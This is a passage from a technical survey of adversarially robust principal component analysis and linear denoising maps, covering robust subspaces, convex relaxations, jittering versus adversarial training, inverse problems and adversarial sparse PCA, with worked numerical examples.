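With the evenly spread direction, the adversary can move the reconstruction by 1, the full length of a unit data point. This direction has a lower worst-case error than the single coordinate only if it captures at least 0.99 more squared length per sample. The third vector has a small κ even though none of its entries are zero, so approximate sparsity is enough to keep κ small.

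For k > 1, κ is the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace. A sparse basis does not guarantee a small κ. For example, suppose the basis consists of four unit vectors, each spread evenly over a separate set of 25 of the 100 coordinates. Each has an ℓ1 norm of 5, but their span contains the unit vector spread evenly over all 100, so κ is 10. Unlike some measures of sparsity in the literature, κ does not depend on the choice of basis for the subspace.

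The best achievable robustness worsens as the dimension k of the subspace grows. If the entries of e are random signs, the average of ‖Pe‖² is k, so some choice of signs moves the reconstruction by at least √k. For ℓ∞ perturbations, κ therefore lies between √k and √d. For a general q-norm, the dual norm replaces the ℓ1 norm, and the upper bound on κ becomes d^(1/2 − 1/q).

### The relaxation and the rounding

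Minimising the error exactly is computationally hard even for k = 1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, assuming the small set expansion hypothesis, a standard conjecture. Computing κ for a given projector is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues therefore solve a convex relaxation and round its solution to a projector.

The relaxation replaces P with a symmetric matrix Z whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most k, much as REAPER does. The error ‖X‖² − trace(XXᵀZ) is linear in Z. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the limit on κ becomes a requirement that non-negative numbers t₁, …, t_d exist for which

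diag(t₁, …, t_d) − Z has no negative eigenvalue, and t₁ + … + t_d ≤ (π/2)κ².

If no entry of e exceeds 1 in absolute value, then eᵀZe ≤ Σtᵢeᵢ² ≤ Σtᵢ. For a projector P, eᵀPe = ‖Pe‖², so Σtᵢ certifies robustness by giving an upper bound on κ². For a single direction v, choosing tᵢ = |vᵢ|·‖v‖₁ makes the bound exact. For other projectors, the best bound of this form can exceed κ², but by at most a factor of π/2. Including that factor in the limit ensures that the relaxation does not exclude any allowed projector.

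The rounding uses a positive number γ chosen by the user.

1. Compute the eigenvectors of Z and discard those with eigenvalues below γ/(1 + γ).
2. If more than k remain, keep the k that capture the most variance.
3. Return the projector onto their span.

Raising a kept eigenvector's eigenvalue to 1 multiplies that eigenvalue by at most 1 + 1/γ, so the returned projector's κ is at most √((π/2)(1 + 1/γ)) times the limit.

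The error bound follows from a similar comparison. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds a fraction 1 − λ of the variance along it to the relaxation's error. Discarding it in step 1 adds all of that variance, which is at most 1 + γ times as much. Awasthi and colleagues count the loss in step 2 separately and get an error of at most 2 + γ times the optimum. They reach 1 + γ only by letting the rank grow to (1 + 1/γ)k. A tighter analysis gives 1 + γ without the extra rank, because the loss in step 2 is no larger than what the kept eigenvectors already add to the relaxation's error.

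With γ = π/2, the PCA error and κ² are each within a factor of 1 + π/2 ≈ 2.57 of their targets. So the worst-case reconstruction error is within about the same factor of the best possible for a projector of rank k, if the user tries a fine enough grid of limits.

Some loss in κ is unavoidable for an efficient algorithm. If the data exactly fill a k-dimensional subspace, only one projector has zero error, and an algorithm that guarantees that projector's κ to within some factor has estimated an operator norm to within the same factor. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this estimation is known to be hard for factors below √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. The hardness proof covers only exact minimisation, so it remains open whether a constant-factor loss in the error is also necessary.

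A guarantee within a constant factor of the optimal error is useful only when that error is small. If the best robust subspace misses more than 39% of the data's total squared length, a factor of 2.57 allows the algorithm to miss all of it. The guarantee is therefore consistent with a negative result for the same problem stated as maximising the captured variance. Under the small set expansion hypothesis, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the maximum.

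### A measurement on images

To test whether real data have robust subspaces, Awasthi and colleagues examined CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each of the three colour channels has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. They converted each channel to the discrete cosine basis, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, and projected it onto a robust 200-dimensional subspace.

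The subspaces captured more than 99% of the signal, with κ between 19 and 21. For 200 dimensions, κ can range from about 14.1 to √1,024 = 32. The added error grows with κ², so it is 35% to 43% of its maximum. These figures do not apply to an adversary who can change each pixel by a fixed amount, because the perturbation budget here applies to the wave coefficients and κ depends on the basis.

General-purpose solvers are slow for the relaxation at this size. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead search for robust subspaces with a heuristic based on sparse PCA. They then certify κ with a fast algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the numbers tᵢ. Each round requires computing only a leading eigenvector and gives a valid upper bound on κ, so the user can stop after any round.

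### When every training sample is perturbed

So far the training data have been clean. Suppose instead that an adversary has changed every coordinate of every training sample by up to δ. The learner must use only the corrupted matrix to find a subspace that fits the clean matrix X.

Awasthi and colleagues add one step before the relaxation. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this step moves every entry of the corrupted matrix towards zero by δ, stopping at zero. The resulting matrix X′ has the smallest Frobenius norm of all matrices within δ of the corrupted one. The clean matrix X is also within δ, so the norm of X′ is at most that of X.

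Suppose that some rank-k projector P has operator norm at most κ and leaves out only a fraction ε of the squared norm of X. The proof has three steps.

1. Each entry of X′ differs from the clean entry by at most 2δ, so applying P moves each sample by at most 2κδ. P therefore captures nearly as much of X′ as of X.
2. Since X′ is no longer than X in total, P misses little of X′, and the rounding algorithm finds a projector P̂ that also misses little.
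3. P̂ is robust too, so it captures nearly as much of X as of X′.

The denoising matters in step 2. Without it, the adversary could add so much length in other directions that no k-dimensional subspace fits the corrupted data. The final guarantee is that P̂ has a κ of the same order as the limit and that, for any η > 0, its error on the clean data is at most of order

(ε + η)‖X‖² + nκ²δ²/η.

For a fixed η, the additive term is of order κ²δ² per sample.

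Recovery can succeed even when the perturbation is longer than the signal, as in the following example. In 10,000 dimensions, let v have 100 entries of 0.1 and zeros elsewhere, and let the clean samples be v and −v in equal numbers. Then κ = 10. With δ = 0.02, a perturbation can have Euclidean length 2, twice that of a clean sample. An adversary can add the same pattern of ±0.02 outside the 100 signal coordinates, with a random overall sign for each sample. This creates a direction with variance 3.96, compared with 1 for v, so PCA returns the adversary's direction.

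The denoising step sets all these added entries to zero. The adversary can change an entry of 0.1 to anything from 0.08 to 0.12, and denoising then leaves it between 0.06 and 0.1. The signal survives because it is concentrated in a few coordinates where it exceeds δ. If it were spread evenly over all 10,000 coordinates, each entry would be 0.01, and the adversary could erase it. PCP's incoherence condition requires nearly the opposite, a signal spread over many coordinates.

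For data of rank one, an error of order κ²δ² per sample is unavoidable if δ is small enough. In the example, the adversary can raise 50 of the signal entries to 0.12 and lower the other 50 to 0.08. The corrupted samples then lie exactly on a new line, which is slightly more robust than the true one, so no algorithm can determine whether the data are corrupted or clean. Projecting the clean samples onto the new line leaves a squared error of 0.038, close to κ²δ² = 0.04.

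If the error is measured in operator norm, the efficient algorithm has a weaker guarantee. It either returns a subspace that also works for the clean data or reports that the corruption was substantial or that no good robust subspace exists. Awasthi and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can always return a good subspace in this case.

They also use the robust subspace in place of PCA to start a clustering algorithm. The algorithm then tolerates ℓ∞ perturbations up to order 1/κ for data of unit scale, whereas earlier methods tolerate only order 1/√d.

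### Gaussian data

The guarantee above concerns the reconstruction error. In *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations*, Awasthi and colleagues ask how accurately one can recover the subspace itself. The clean samples come from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and P projects onto its top k eigenvectors. An adversary sees all the samples and changes each coordinate by up to δ.

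The algorithm subtracts samples in pairs to remove the mean. It then solves a similar relaxation, with an extra limit on the sum of the absolute entries of Z, and takes the top k eigenvectors. If κδ is at most a small constant times (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)/√(kλ₁), the result satisfies

‖P̂ − P‖² ≤ C·√(kλ₁)·κδ/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁) + t,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm, C is a constant and t is a sampling error that shrinks as n grows. To reach a given t, the algorithm needs a number of samples of order

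k²κ⁴ · λ₁²/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁)² · log(d)/t².

An exhaustive search would need only κ² in place of κ⁴, which means 100 times fewer samples for κ = 10. Efficient algorithms probably cannot match this, because doing so even for k = 1 would contradict a standard assumption about how hard it is to find hidden cliques in random graphs.

The remaining error does not disappear with more data, and a lower bound nearly matches it. The lower bound holds for every covariance matrix, whereas most lower bounds in statistics show only that some distribution is hard to estimate. It requires that κ ≥ 2k and that δ lies between √(kλ₁)·κ/d and √(kλ₁)/κ. For each such matrix there is another with almost the same κ, whose samples the adversary can make indistinguishable from those of the first. The squared distance between the two subspaces is at least of order √(k/λ₁)·κδ, up to logarithmic factors. When the gap λₖ −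 λₖ₊₁ is comparable to λ₁, this agrees with the algorithm's error. For smaller gaps the two bounds can differ, because the lower bound does not depend on the gap.

These errors are proportional to κδ, which is larger than κ²δ² when κδ is below 1. The adversary gains the extra damage by using new coordinates. In the 10,000-dimensional example, suppose that the true direction also has entries of 0.02 in 500 further coordinates. The adversary can erase them all, which removes a squared length of 500 × 0.02² = 0.2. This equals κδ and is five times κ²δ². (The extra entries would nearly double κ. The actual proof makes them smaller by logarithmic factors so that κ hardly changes.)

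The earlier guarantee for reconstruction error has the same order. For samples of unit length, the sum of the terms η and κ²δ²/η is smallest at η = κδ, where both equal κδ. For k = 1, the Gaussian lower bound also applies to reconstruction, so no method can do much better in general.

### Low-rank and sparse projections in front of a classifier

Projecting the input before classifying it can make a classifier more robust. Suppose a classifier first applies P, and no perturbation of Euclidean length up to ρ changes its prediction for some input. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size δ moves Px by at most κδ, so it cannot change the prediction if δ is at most ρ/κ. Without the projection, the perturbation can have Euclidean length up to √d δ, so the guarantee holds only for δ up to ρ/√d. For the CIFAR-10 subspaces, κ is around 20 and √d is 32, so projecting makes the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius about 1.6 times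 as large for the same ρ.

Awasthi, Jain and their co-authors obtain ρ by randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common prediction. Adding noise only within a PCA subspace allows stronger noise for the same loss of signal. Among CIFAR-10 networks that were provably correct on at least 35% of images for perturbations of Euclidean length 1, those using their method were about 65% accurate on clean images, compared with about 50% for the previous method. The previous method did better for very small perturbations, because the projection discards some information.

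Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared PCA with sparse PCA as the first layer of a classifier. For linear classifiers they derived exact certificates. Let W be the matrix that computes the components and u the classifier's weights, so that the sign of uᵀWx + b decides between two classes. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size δ changes this score by at most δ‖Wᵀu‖₁. The prediction is therefore safe for every δ below

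|uᵀWx + b| / ‖Wᵀu‖₁.

For an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 norm of Wᵀu replaces the ℓ1 norm. With more than two classes, the same test compares the predicted class with each alternative. For a score of 1 in the 100-dimensional example, the safe ℓ∞ radius is 0.1 if the classifier uses the evenly spread direction and 1 if it uses a single coordinate.

For a nonlinear classifier, we have only an upper bound on how far the output can move. This bound is the product of the budget, the ∞→2 operator norm of W, and the classifier's Lipschitz constant (the most it can magnify a change in its input).

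The experiments used a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers on top of 100 to 200 components. The data were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs. On MNIST, each sparse component kept about 5% of its weights. Both versions had nearly the same accuracy on clean images.

| MNIST, one-step gradient attack on every pixel | PCA | Sparse PCA |
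|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at δ = 0.1 | below 80% | above 95% |
| Accuracy at δ = 0.2 | near chance | about 70% |

The advantage of sparse PCA was even larger under stronger attacks that take many gradient steps. The pattern was similar on the aeroplane and frog images, but accuracy was lower. The advantage was slight against an attack that only queries the model's outputs. Using more components raised accuracy on clean images but made both versions somewhat less robust.

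Steunou and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller norms of W, but this explanation is incomplete. For ℓ2 attacks, the relevant norm is the largest singular value of W. The paper normalises the rows of W to unit length, so this value is at least 1. PCA already attains 1, so sparse PCA cannot improve on it. For ℓ∞ attacks, sparse components can help, but 200 components with about 39 pixels each can still cover the whole image. Their span can then have a large κ, as in the example with four blocks of 25 coordinates. Measuring the ∞→2 norm of both projections would show whether this norm accounts for the difference in accuracy.

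## The best linear reconstruction map under worst-case noise

When an ℓ2 adversary perturbs the input and the target is the clean point, every orthogonal projector adds the same squared error, δ² per sample. A map that also shrinks its output passes on less of the perturbation but reproduces clean inputs less accurately, so the best linear map must balance these two errors.

### Shrinking a projection

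Take the map αP, with α between 0 and 1, and let s = ‖Px‖ be the length of the projected signal. Shrinking shortens the output by (1 − α)s. The adversary does best by pushing the input towards the origin along Px, which shortens the output by a further αδ. The worst-case squared error is therefore

‖r‖² + ((1 − α)s + αδ)².

Averaged over the data, the second term is a quadratic function of α:

(1 − α)²E[s²] + 2α(1 − α)δE[s] + α²δ².

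Its minimum depends on the budget:

- If δ is at most E[s], the best α is 1, so shrinking does not help.
- If δ is at least E[s²]/E[s], the best α is 0, and the map returns zero for every input.
- In between, α = (E[s²] − δE[s])/(E[s²] − 2δE[s] + δ²).

For example, suppose s is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Then E[s] = 2 and E[s²] = 5, so the thresholds are 2 and 2.5. At δ = 2.25, the best α is about 0.47, which gives an error of 4.76 within the subspace, compared with 5.06 for the plain projector and 5 for the zero map.

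Partial shrinkage helps only if the sample lengths s vary. If every sample has the same s, the error is the square of a weighted average of s and δ, so either α = 1 or α = 0 is best. For Gaussian data with E[s²] = 1 and equal variance in k directions, partial shrinkage is best when δ is between 0.80 and 1.25 for k = 1, but only between 0.975 and 1.025 for k = 10.

If the data lie exactly in the subspace and no sample is shorter than δ, the plain projector P has the smallest worst-case error of any linear map, not only those of the form αP. To prove this, consider an adversary who moves each sample by δ along its own line through the origin, inwards with probability (1 + δ/s)/2, where s is the sample's length, and outwards otherwise. A least-squares calculation shows that P minimizes the expected error against this adversary, and that this minimum is δ². Every linear map therefore has a worst-case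 error of at least δ², and P achieves this bound.

Shrinkage can also change which subspace is best. Suppose every sample has a horizontal coordinate of ±1, and one sample in 100 also has a vertical coordinate of ±9.9. The variance is 1 horizontally and 0.98 vertically. At δ = 0.9, the horizontal projector has a worst-case error of 1.79, but the vertical projector with α = 0.55 has a worst-case error of 1.49. The direction of the outliers is therefore better when shrinkage is allowed, and it also has the larger worst-case captured variance.

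Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, derived the same thresholds for each direction separately. Their adversary can move every principal component by up to δ, which is an ℓ∞ budget in rotated coordinates. For Gaussian data, the best map keeps a component unchanged if its standard deviation is at least 1.25δ and drops it if its standard deviation is at most 0.80δ. The budget therefore determines how many components remain, whereas in PCA the user chooses that number. For an ℓ2 budget, Burger and colleagues proved that a best map of this kind exists but found no closed formula for it.

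### Random noise and an adversary together

Krainovic and colleagues found an explicit solution for inputs that also contain random noise. They assume that the clean signals are Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction of a k-dimensional subspace. Let c² be the average squared length of a signal, and let z² be the average squared length of the part of the random noise that lies in the subspace. The adversary then adds a perturbation of length at most δ. As k grows, the best linear map approaches αP, where P projects onto the signal subspace and

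α = (c² − δcz/√(c² + z² − δ²)) / (c² + z²) if δ < c,

and α = 0 otherwise.

Without an adversary, α is c²/(c² + z²). This gives the Wiener filter, the linear map with the smallest expected squared error under random noise. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives the same kind of rescaled projection for low-rank Gaussian data. Without random noise, α stays at 1 until δ reaches c and then drops to 0. This agrees with the earlier calculation because Gaussian signals in many dimensions have nearly the same length.

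The table applies the formula to c² = 1 and z² = 0.16. The third column is the error from random noise and shrinkage alone.

| Perturbation energy δ² | Best α | Error without a perturbation | Worst-case error | Worst-case error of the Wiener filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.176 | 0.578 | 0.644 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.242 | 0.792 | 0.962 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.390 | 0.936 | 1.250 |
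| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.521 |

At δ² = 0.25, the robust map lowers the worst-case error by 10% and raises the error on unperturbed inputs by 27%. In general, the error on unperturbed inputs is c²z²/(c² + z² − δ²), which grows with δ. The benefit of robustness is modest here. At δ² = 0.5, even the best linear map has a worst-case error of 0.79, compared with 1 for returning zero for every input.

The proof has four steps.

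1. Restrict the adversary to perturbations inside the signal subspace, which can only lower the error. Flipping the sign of the noise outside the subspace does not change its distribution, and averaging over both signs proves that a map gains nothing by using this noise. Only the k × k part of W that acts within the subspace then matters.
2. Use the dual formula for the inner maximum to replace the search for a perturbation with a minimisation over one number.
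3. By convexity, replacing the singular values of the k × k part with a suitable average does not raise the resulting lower bound. The bound is therefore lowest for a multiple of the identity.
4. Minimise (αδ + √((1 − α)²c² + α²z²))² over α. The map αP has an error no larger than this, so it matches the lower bound.

The worst perturbation for αP points in the direction of the error the map already makes within the subspace, so it shortens the signal further and amplifies the noise. The printed formula has the wrong sign on the signal term, which would make the perturbation partly cancel the shrinkage. The theorem compares only linear maps, so a nonlinear method could have a smaller worst-case error.

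### Why jittering gives the same map

Jittering means training with random Gaussian noise added to the inputs while the targets stay clean. If the added noise has average squared length j² within the signal subspace, the best map is again a shrunken projector, with α = c²/(c² + z² + j²). Krainovic and colleagues set this equal to the robust α and solved for the noise level:

j² = (δ²z² + δcz√(c² + z² − δ²)) / (c² − δ²).

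For c² = 1, z² = 0.16 and δ² = 0.25, this gives j² = 0.31. Training with this much noise produces the optimal robust map without searching for adversarial perturbations. The noise energy differs from the adversary's budget, so setting j = δ would give the wrong map.

The equivalence depends on equal variances. Jittering adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared singular values of W, whereas the damage an ℓ2 adversary can do depends mainly on the largest one. When all signal directions have the same variance, both give the same α in every direction.

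When variances are unequal, jittering shrinks low-variance directions more. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, showed that jittering with noise of variance τ² per coordinate scales a direction of variance v by v/(v + τ²). With τ² = 0.1, this factor is 0.91 for a variance of 1 and 0.5 for a variance of 0.1. But if the data have no other noise and no sample is shorter than δ, then by the earlier argument the best robust map shrinks neither direction.

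Pretorius and colleagues also compared jittering with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights of the encoder and decoder. Jittering acts like weight decay with a separate penalty for each direction, and training with it is faster. The learning curves in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 approximately matched the predicted ones.

*Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning* (DeLise, Loh et al., 2025) derives the best linear encoder–decoder of a given rank k, including for noisy inputs. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the solution keeps the top k principal directions and scales the component along each by v/(v + τ²).

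Even a little jittering can help when there are few samples. In the first section's two-point example, the diagonal projector and the copying map both have zero training error. The squared singular values sum to 1 for the projector and 2 for the copying map, so jittering favours the projector, which is more robust.

### Training on a limited number of samples

The formulas so far assume that the distribution of the data is known. In *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime*, Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) calculated the error of a full-rank linear denoiser trained on n Gaussian samples of d coordinates each, with one noisy copy per sample. If n > d and the training noise matches the test noise, this error in high dimensions is n/(n − d) times that of the Wiener filter, at least when the signal and noise covariances have the same eigenvectors.

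Suppose the signal energy is 1, the noise energy is 0.16, and both are spread equally over all coordinates. With three samples per coordinate, the learned map has an error of 0.207, compared with 0.138 for the Wiener filter and 0.16 for leaving the noisy input unchanged. The best training noise here is zero, which makes the learned map the identity. Ghane and colleagues found that the best training noise generally differs from the test noise, so the best level for unlimited data can be a poor choice for a small data set.

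Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections*, studied the opposite case, with fewer samples than coordinates and an autoencoder of rank k. Let X be the clean data and A the noise added to them. The smallest map that minimises the training error is

W = Xₖ(X + A)⁺,

where Xₖ is the best rank-k approximation of X and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. The test error has two main parts. A larger k lowers the part that comes from missing or distorted signal, but raises the part that comes from noise passing through the map. The second part is proportional to 1/(d − n), so it becomes very large when d is only slightly above n. Ordinary PCA has no such peak. A skip connection, which adds the input directly to the output, makes the peak much smaller.

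Both papers assume that the noise is drawn once and kept fixed. Jittering usually draws new noise at every training step, which averages out the effect of any one draw. The fully trained linear map then has an operator norm below 1 for any number of samples, but it can still be inaccurate when there are few clean samples.

### Reconstruction from indirect measurements

In medical imaging and similar applications, the input is a set of measurements y = Ax + noise for a known matrix A, rather than a noisy copy of x. Some directions of x may hardly affect the measurements. If A scales a direction by a factor a, an exact inverse must scale the corresponding measurement by 1/a, which greatly amplifies perturbations when a is small.

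Krainovic and colleagues have a conjecture for the best robust map in this setting. Their proof for denoising does not carry over, so they assume that in high dimensions the minimisation in the dual formula can be done once for the average sample instead of separately for each one. Their general formula simplifies considerably when there is no random noise. The best map then multiplies the measurement of each direction by the smaller of

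1/a and λa,

where λ is a number that depends on δ and the singular values of A. The map inverts strong measurements exactly and suppresses weak ones. Jittering instead uses the factor a/(a² + j²) for signals of energy 1, which also shrinks the strong measurements. No single noise level can reproduce the robust map when the values of a differ.

For example, suppose a = 1 for half of the signal directions and a = 0.2 for the other half, with signal energy 1 and δ² = 0.05. The exact inverse has a worst-case error of 1.25, which is worse than returning zero. Under the conjecture, the optimal factors are 1 and 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.53. The best jittering level gives about 0.61, so jittering achieves most of the possible improvement. Krainovic and colleagues also found small gaps in their simulations, and their adversarially trained linear maps had essentially the worst-case error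 that the conjecture predicts.

An earlier result by Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, leads to a different filter. They minimise the error on clean measurements plus a weight w times the error on perturbed ones. For data with mean zero and equal variance in all directions, the best linear map uses the smaller of 1/a and a cap q. If the cap applies to the m smallest singular values a₁, …, aₘ, then

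q = (a₁ + … + aₘ) / (a₁² + … + aₘ² + δ²w/(1 + w)).

With singular values 1 and 0.1, δ = 0.1 and w = 1, the cap reduces the larger factor from 10 to 6.7. (At δ = 0.5 the cap applies to both directions and equals 0.97. The paper's own two-dimensional example always caps only the weaker direction, which is not optimal for such large perturbations.)

This theorem assumes a weaker adversary, who must choose one perturbation for all samples. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be the worst perturbation for any individual sample. Yet the best map can shrink more against this weaker adversary. In the example where s is 1 or 3, if the signals have mean zero and δ = 1, the best α is 0.83 against a common perturbation but 1 against separate ones. An adversary who chooses a perturbation for each sample can push in the direction of the error that shrinking causes, so shrinking helps less.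 A common perturbation cannot match all of these directions at once.

Burger and colleagues extended their thresholds to indirect measurements by replacing δ with δ/a, so the map drops weakly measured directions. They also proved that adversarial training is a convergent regularisation method. As δ tends to zero, the worst-case error in the part of the signal that the measurements determine also tends to zero, for both their directionwise adversary and an ℓ2 budget.

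### Experiments with neural networks

In 2023, Krainovic and colleagues tested jittering on U-nets, a common type of convolutional network for images. The networks were small, with 120,000 parameters for natural images and 480,000 for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The researchers generated attacks using projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a perturbation to increase the error. This method may miss the worst perturbation, so the measured errors are lower bounds on the worst-case error.

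| Task | Worst-case error with jittering |
|---|---|
| Removing Gaussian noise from photographs | About the same as with adversarial training |
| Sharpening blurred photographs | Much better than standard training, but worse than adversarial training |
| Reconstructing knee images from a quarter of the MRI data | Better than standard training, but worse than adversarial training |

In the denoising task, jittering also gave a lower error on unperturbed images than adversarial training. The best noise levels were close to those given by the linear formula when the photographs are treated as lying in a 32,000-dimensional subspace of the 49,152-dimensional image space. When the perturbation energy reached the signal energy, the adversarially trained network returned nearly zero for every input, as the linear theorem predicts. Jittering took about as much computation as standard training, whereas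 adversarial training took more as the number of gradient steps per attack increased. However, jittering tended to produce smoother images, especially in the sharpening task.

Raj and colleagues checked their formula on a linear network with 20-dimensional signals and ten measurements, two of them extremely weak. The trained map differed from the predicted one by 2.4% in Frobenius norm. They then trained nonlinear networks to reconstruct handwritten digits from 100 measurements and faces from 1,000. A second network generated a separate perturbation for each input, so the theorem does not describe this training exactly.

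The adversarially trained networks had lower worst-case errors than networks trained with standard training, weight decay or a limit on how much each layer can amplify its input. When the singular values of A differed by a factor of about two, this advantage stayed roughly constant as the perturbations grew. When the singular values differed by a factor of eight or nine, the advantage was small for clean inputs and increased as the perturbations grew. The linear theory predicts the same dependence on weak measurements.

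## Adversarial PCA: perturbing the code to obtain sparse components

An adversary can also make principal components sparse. Each component normally combines all the input variables, which makes it hard to interpret when the inputs are, say, 55,000 genetic markers. Sparse PCA usually avoids this with an ℓ1 penalty on the encoder, but the user has to choose the penalty's weight, which is difficult because PCA has no target variable to test the choice against. Adversarial PCA (AdvPCA), which Vävinggren and colleagues proposed in 2026, replaces the penalty with an adversary that perturbs the code.

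### Linear regression with an adversary

AdvPCA repeatedly solves a regression problem in which an adversary can shift every input coordinate by up to δ. By the earlier formula for regression, the worst shift adds δ‖β‖₁ to each absolute error, so the problem is to

minimise Σ (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| + δ‖β‖₁)² over β.

Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, multiply out the square:

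Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + 2δ‖β‖₁ · Σ |yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| + nδ²‖β‖₁².

The middle term resembles the lasso penalty, a fixed multiple of ‖β‖₁ that is added to the squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero. Here the multiple is proportional to the total absolute error, so it grows with the noise. Lasso users have to match the penalty to the noise level, which they usually don't know.

In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues proved a bound on the prediction error for every δ above 3‖Xε‖∞/‖ε‖₁, where ε is the vector of noise in the targets. Scaling the noise scales both norms equally, so the threshold does not depend on the noise level. For Gaussian noise, the threshold is of order √(log d / n). Xie and Huo showed that, with δ of this order, the mean squared prediction error is at most of order s·log(d)/n if the true β has s nonzero weights and the data satisfy a standard condition. No method can improve on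 this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Ribeiro and colleagues found the constant 3 too conservative in practice and used 0.5 in one experiment.

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, set the default δ so that a regression on pure noise returns β = 0 in 95% of cases. When they predicted a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes, this default explained 35% of the variance, compared with 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation. When they attacked the test inputs with a budget of 0.2, the default explained more variance than the lasso on all seven data sets, by 3 to 55 percentage points.

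### One component

Let the unit vector α be the decoder and β the encoder, so that x has code βᵀx and reconstruction α(βᵀx). In ordinary PCA the two vectors coincide at the optimum. AdvPCA lets them differ, so the encoder can be sparse even if the decoder is not. The adversary may change the code by up to δ‖β‖₁.

For a single component, this is equivalent to shifting each coordinate of x by up to δ, which can move the code by any amount up to δ‖β‖₁ in either direction. The worst-case squared error against the clean point is

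‖x − ααᵀx‖² + (|βᵀx − αᵀx| + δ‖β‖₁)².

The first term is the ordinary squared residual. The second is the adversarial regression loss, with αᵀx as the target. If β = α, the second term reduces to δ²‖α‖₁², which is the damage κ²δ² that an ℓ∞ adversary does to a rank-one projector.

The four points (3, 0), (3, 2), (−3, 0) and (−3, −2) show how sparsity arises. Their first principal direction is (0.94, 0.35). With the decoder fixed at this direction, the best encoder depends on δ as follows:

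| Budget δ | Best encoder |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | (0.94, 0.35), as in PCA |
| From 1 to 1.23 | The second weight falls from 0.35 to 0 |
| From 1.23 to 3 | (0.94, 0), which reads only the first coordinate |
| Above 3 | (0, 0) |

### Several components

With k components, the decoder A has orthonormal columns α₁, …, αₖ, and the encoder B has columns β₁, …, βₖ. The adversary adds a vector r to the code Bᵀx. Each entry has its own limit, |rⱼ| ≤ δⱼ‖βⱼ‖₁, so the allowed perturbations form a box. The worst-case squared error is

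‖x − AAᵀx‖² + Σⱼ (|βⱼᵀx − αⱼᵀx| + δⱼ‖βⱼ‖₁)².

As with a projector, the adversary can affect only the part of the error inside the decoder's subspace. Since the columns of A are orthonormal, the squared length of that part is the sum of (βⱼᵀx − αⱼᵀx + rⱼ)² over the components. The box constraint lets the adversary choose each rⱼ separately, so the error is largest when each rⱼ has the maximum allowed magnitude and the same sign as βⱼᵀx − αⱼᵀx.

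An input perturbation e is different because it changes all k numbers of the code at once, by Bᵀe. The worst e depends on every column of B, so adding a component would change the others. Vävinggren and colleagues chose the box so that the first components stay the same when k increases, as they do in ordinary PCA.

If every δⱼ equals δ, the box contains every change that an input perturbation of size δ can cause, so the formula is an upper bound on the worst-case error from perturbed inputs. The bound is exact if no two encoder columns use the same variable, but it can be loose otherwise. For example, with the columns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the box lets the code move by up to 2δ, but an input perturbation can move it by at most √2·δ. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) had similarly perturbed the features instead of the inputs for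 kernel regression, a nonlinear method, which also gave a closed form and an upper bound.

The box makes the k encoder problems independent only while the decoder is fixed. The minimiser of the full objective can change with k, although Vävinggren and colleagues conclude that the choice of k has no effect on the solution. In the four-point example from the first section, with a small δ, the best component for k = 1 lies near the diagonal. For k = 2, any orthonormal decoder with a matching encoder reconstructs the clean points perfectly, so only the adversary's contribution matters. That contribution is 16δ² for the two diagonal directions of PCA and 8δ² for the coordinate axes, so the diagonal is not among the best two components.

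### The alternating solver

The solver starts with the ordinary principal directions as the decoder and repeats four steps.

1. Keep A fixed and solve k separate adversarial regressions. The j-th one predicts αⱼᵀx from x and gives βⱼ.
2. Compute the worst perturbation r of each sample's code for the current A and B, and freeze it.
3. Collect the perturbed codes Bᵀx + r as the columns of a matrix Z, and find the A with orthonormal columns that minimises ‖X − AZ‖². This is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If XZᵀ has the singular value decomposition UDVᵀ, the minimiser is A = UₖVᵀ, where Uₖ holds the first k columns of U.
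4. Average the old and new decoders, and replace the average with the nearest matrix that has orthonormal columns.

For the regressions, Vävinggren and colleagues use the 2025 solver of Ribeiro and colleagues. It relies on an identity for sums of non-negative numbers:

(a₀ + … + a_d)² = minimum of a₀²/η₀ + … + a_d²/η_d over positive η's that sum to 1.

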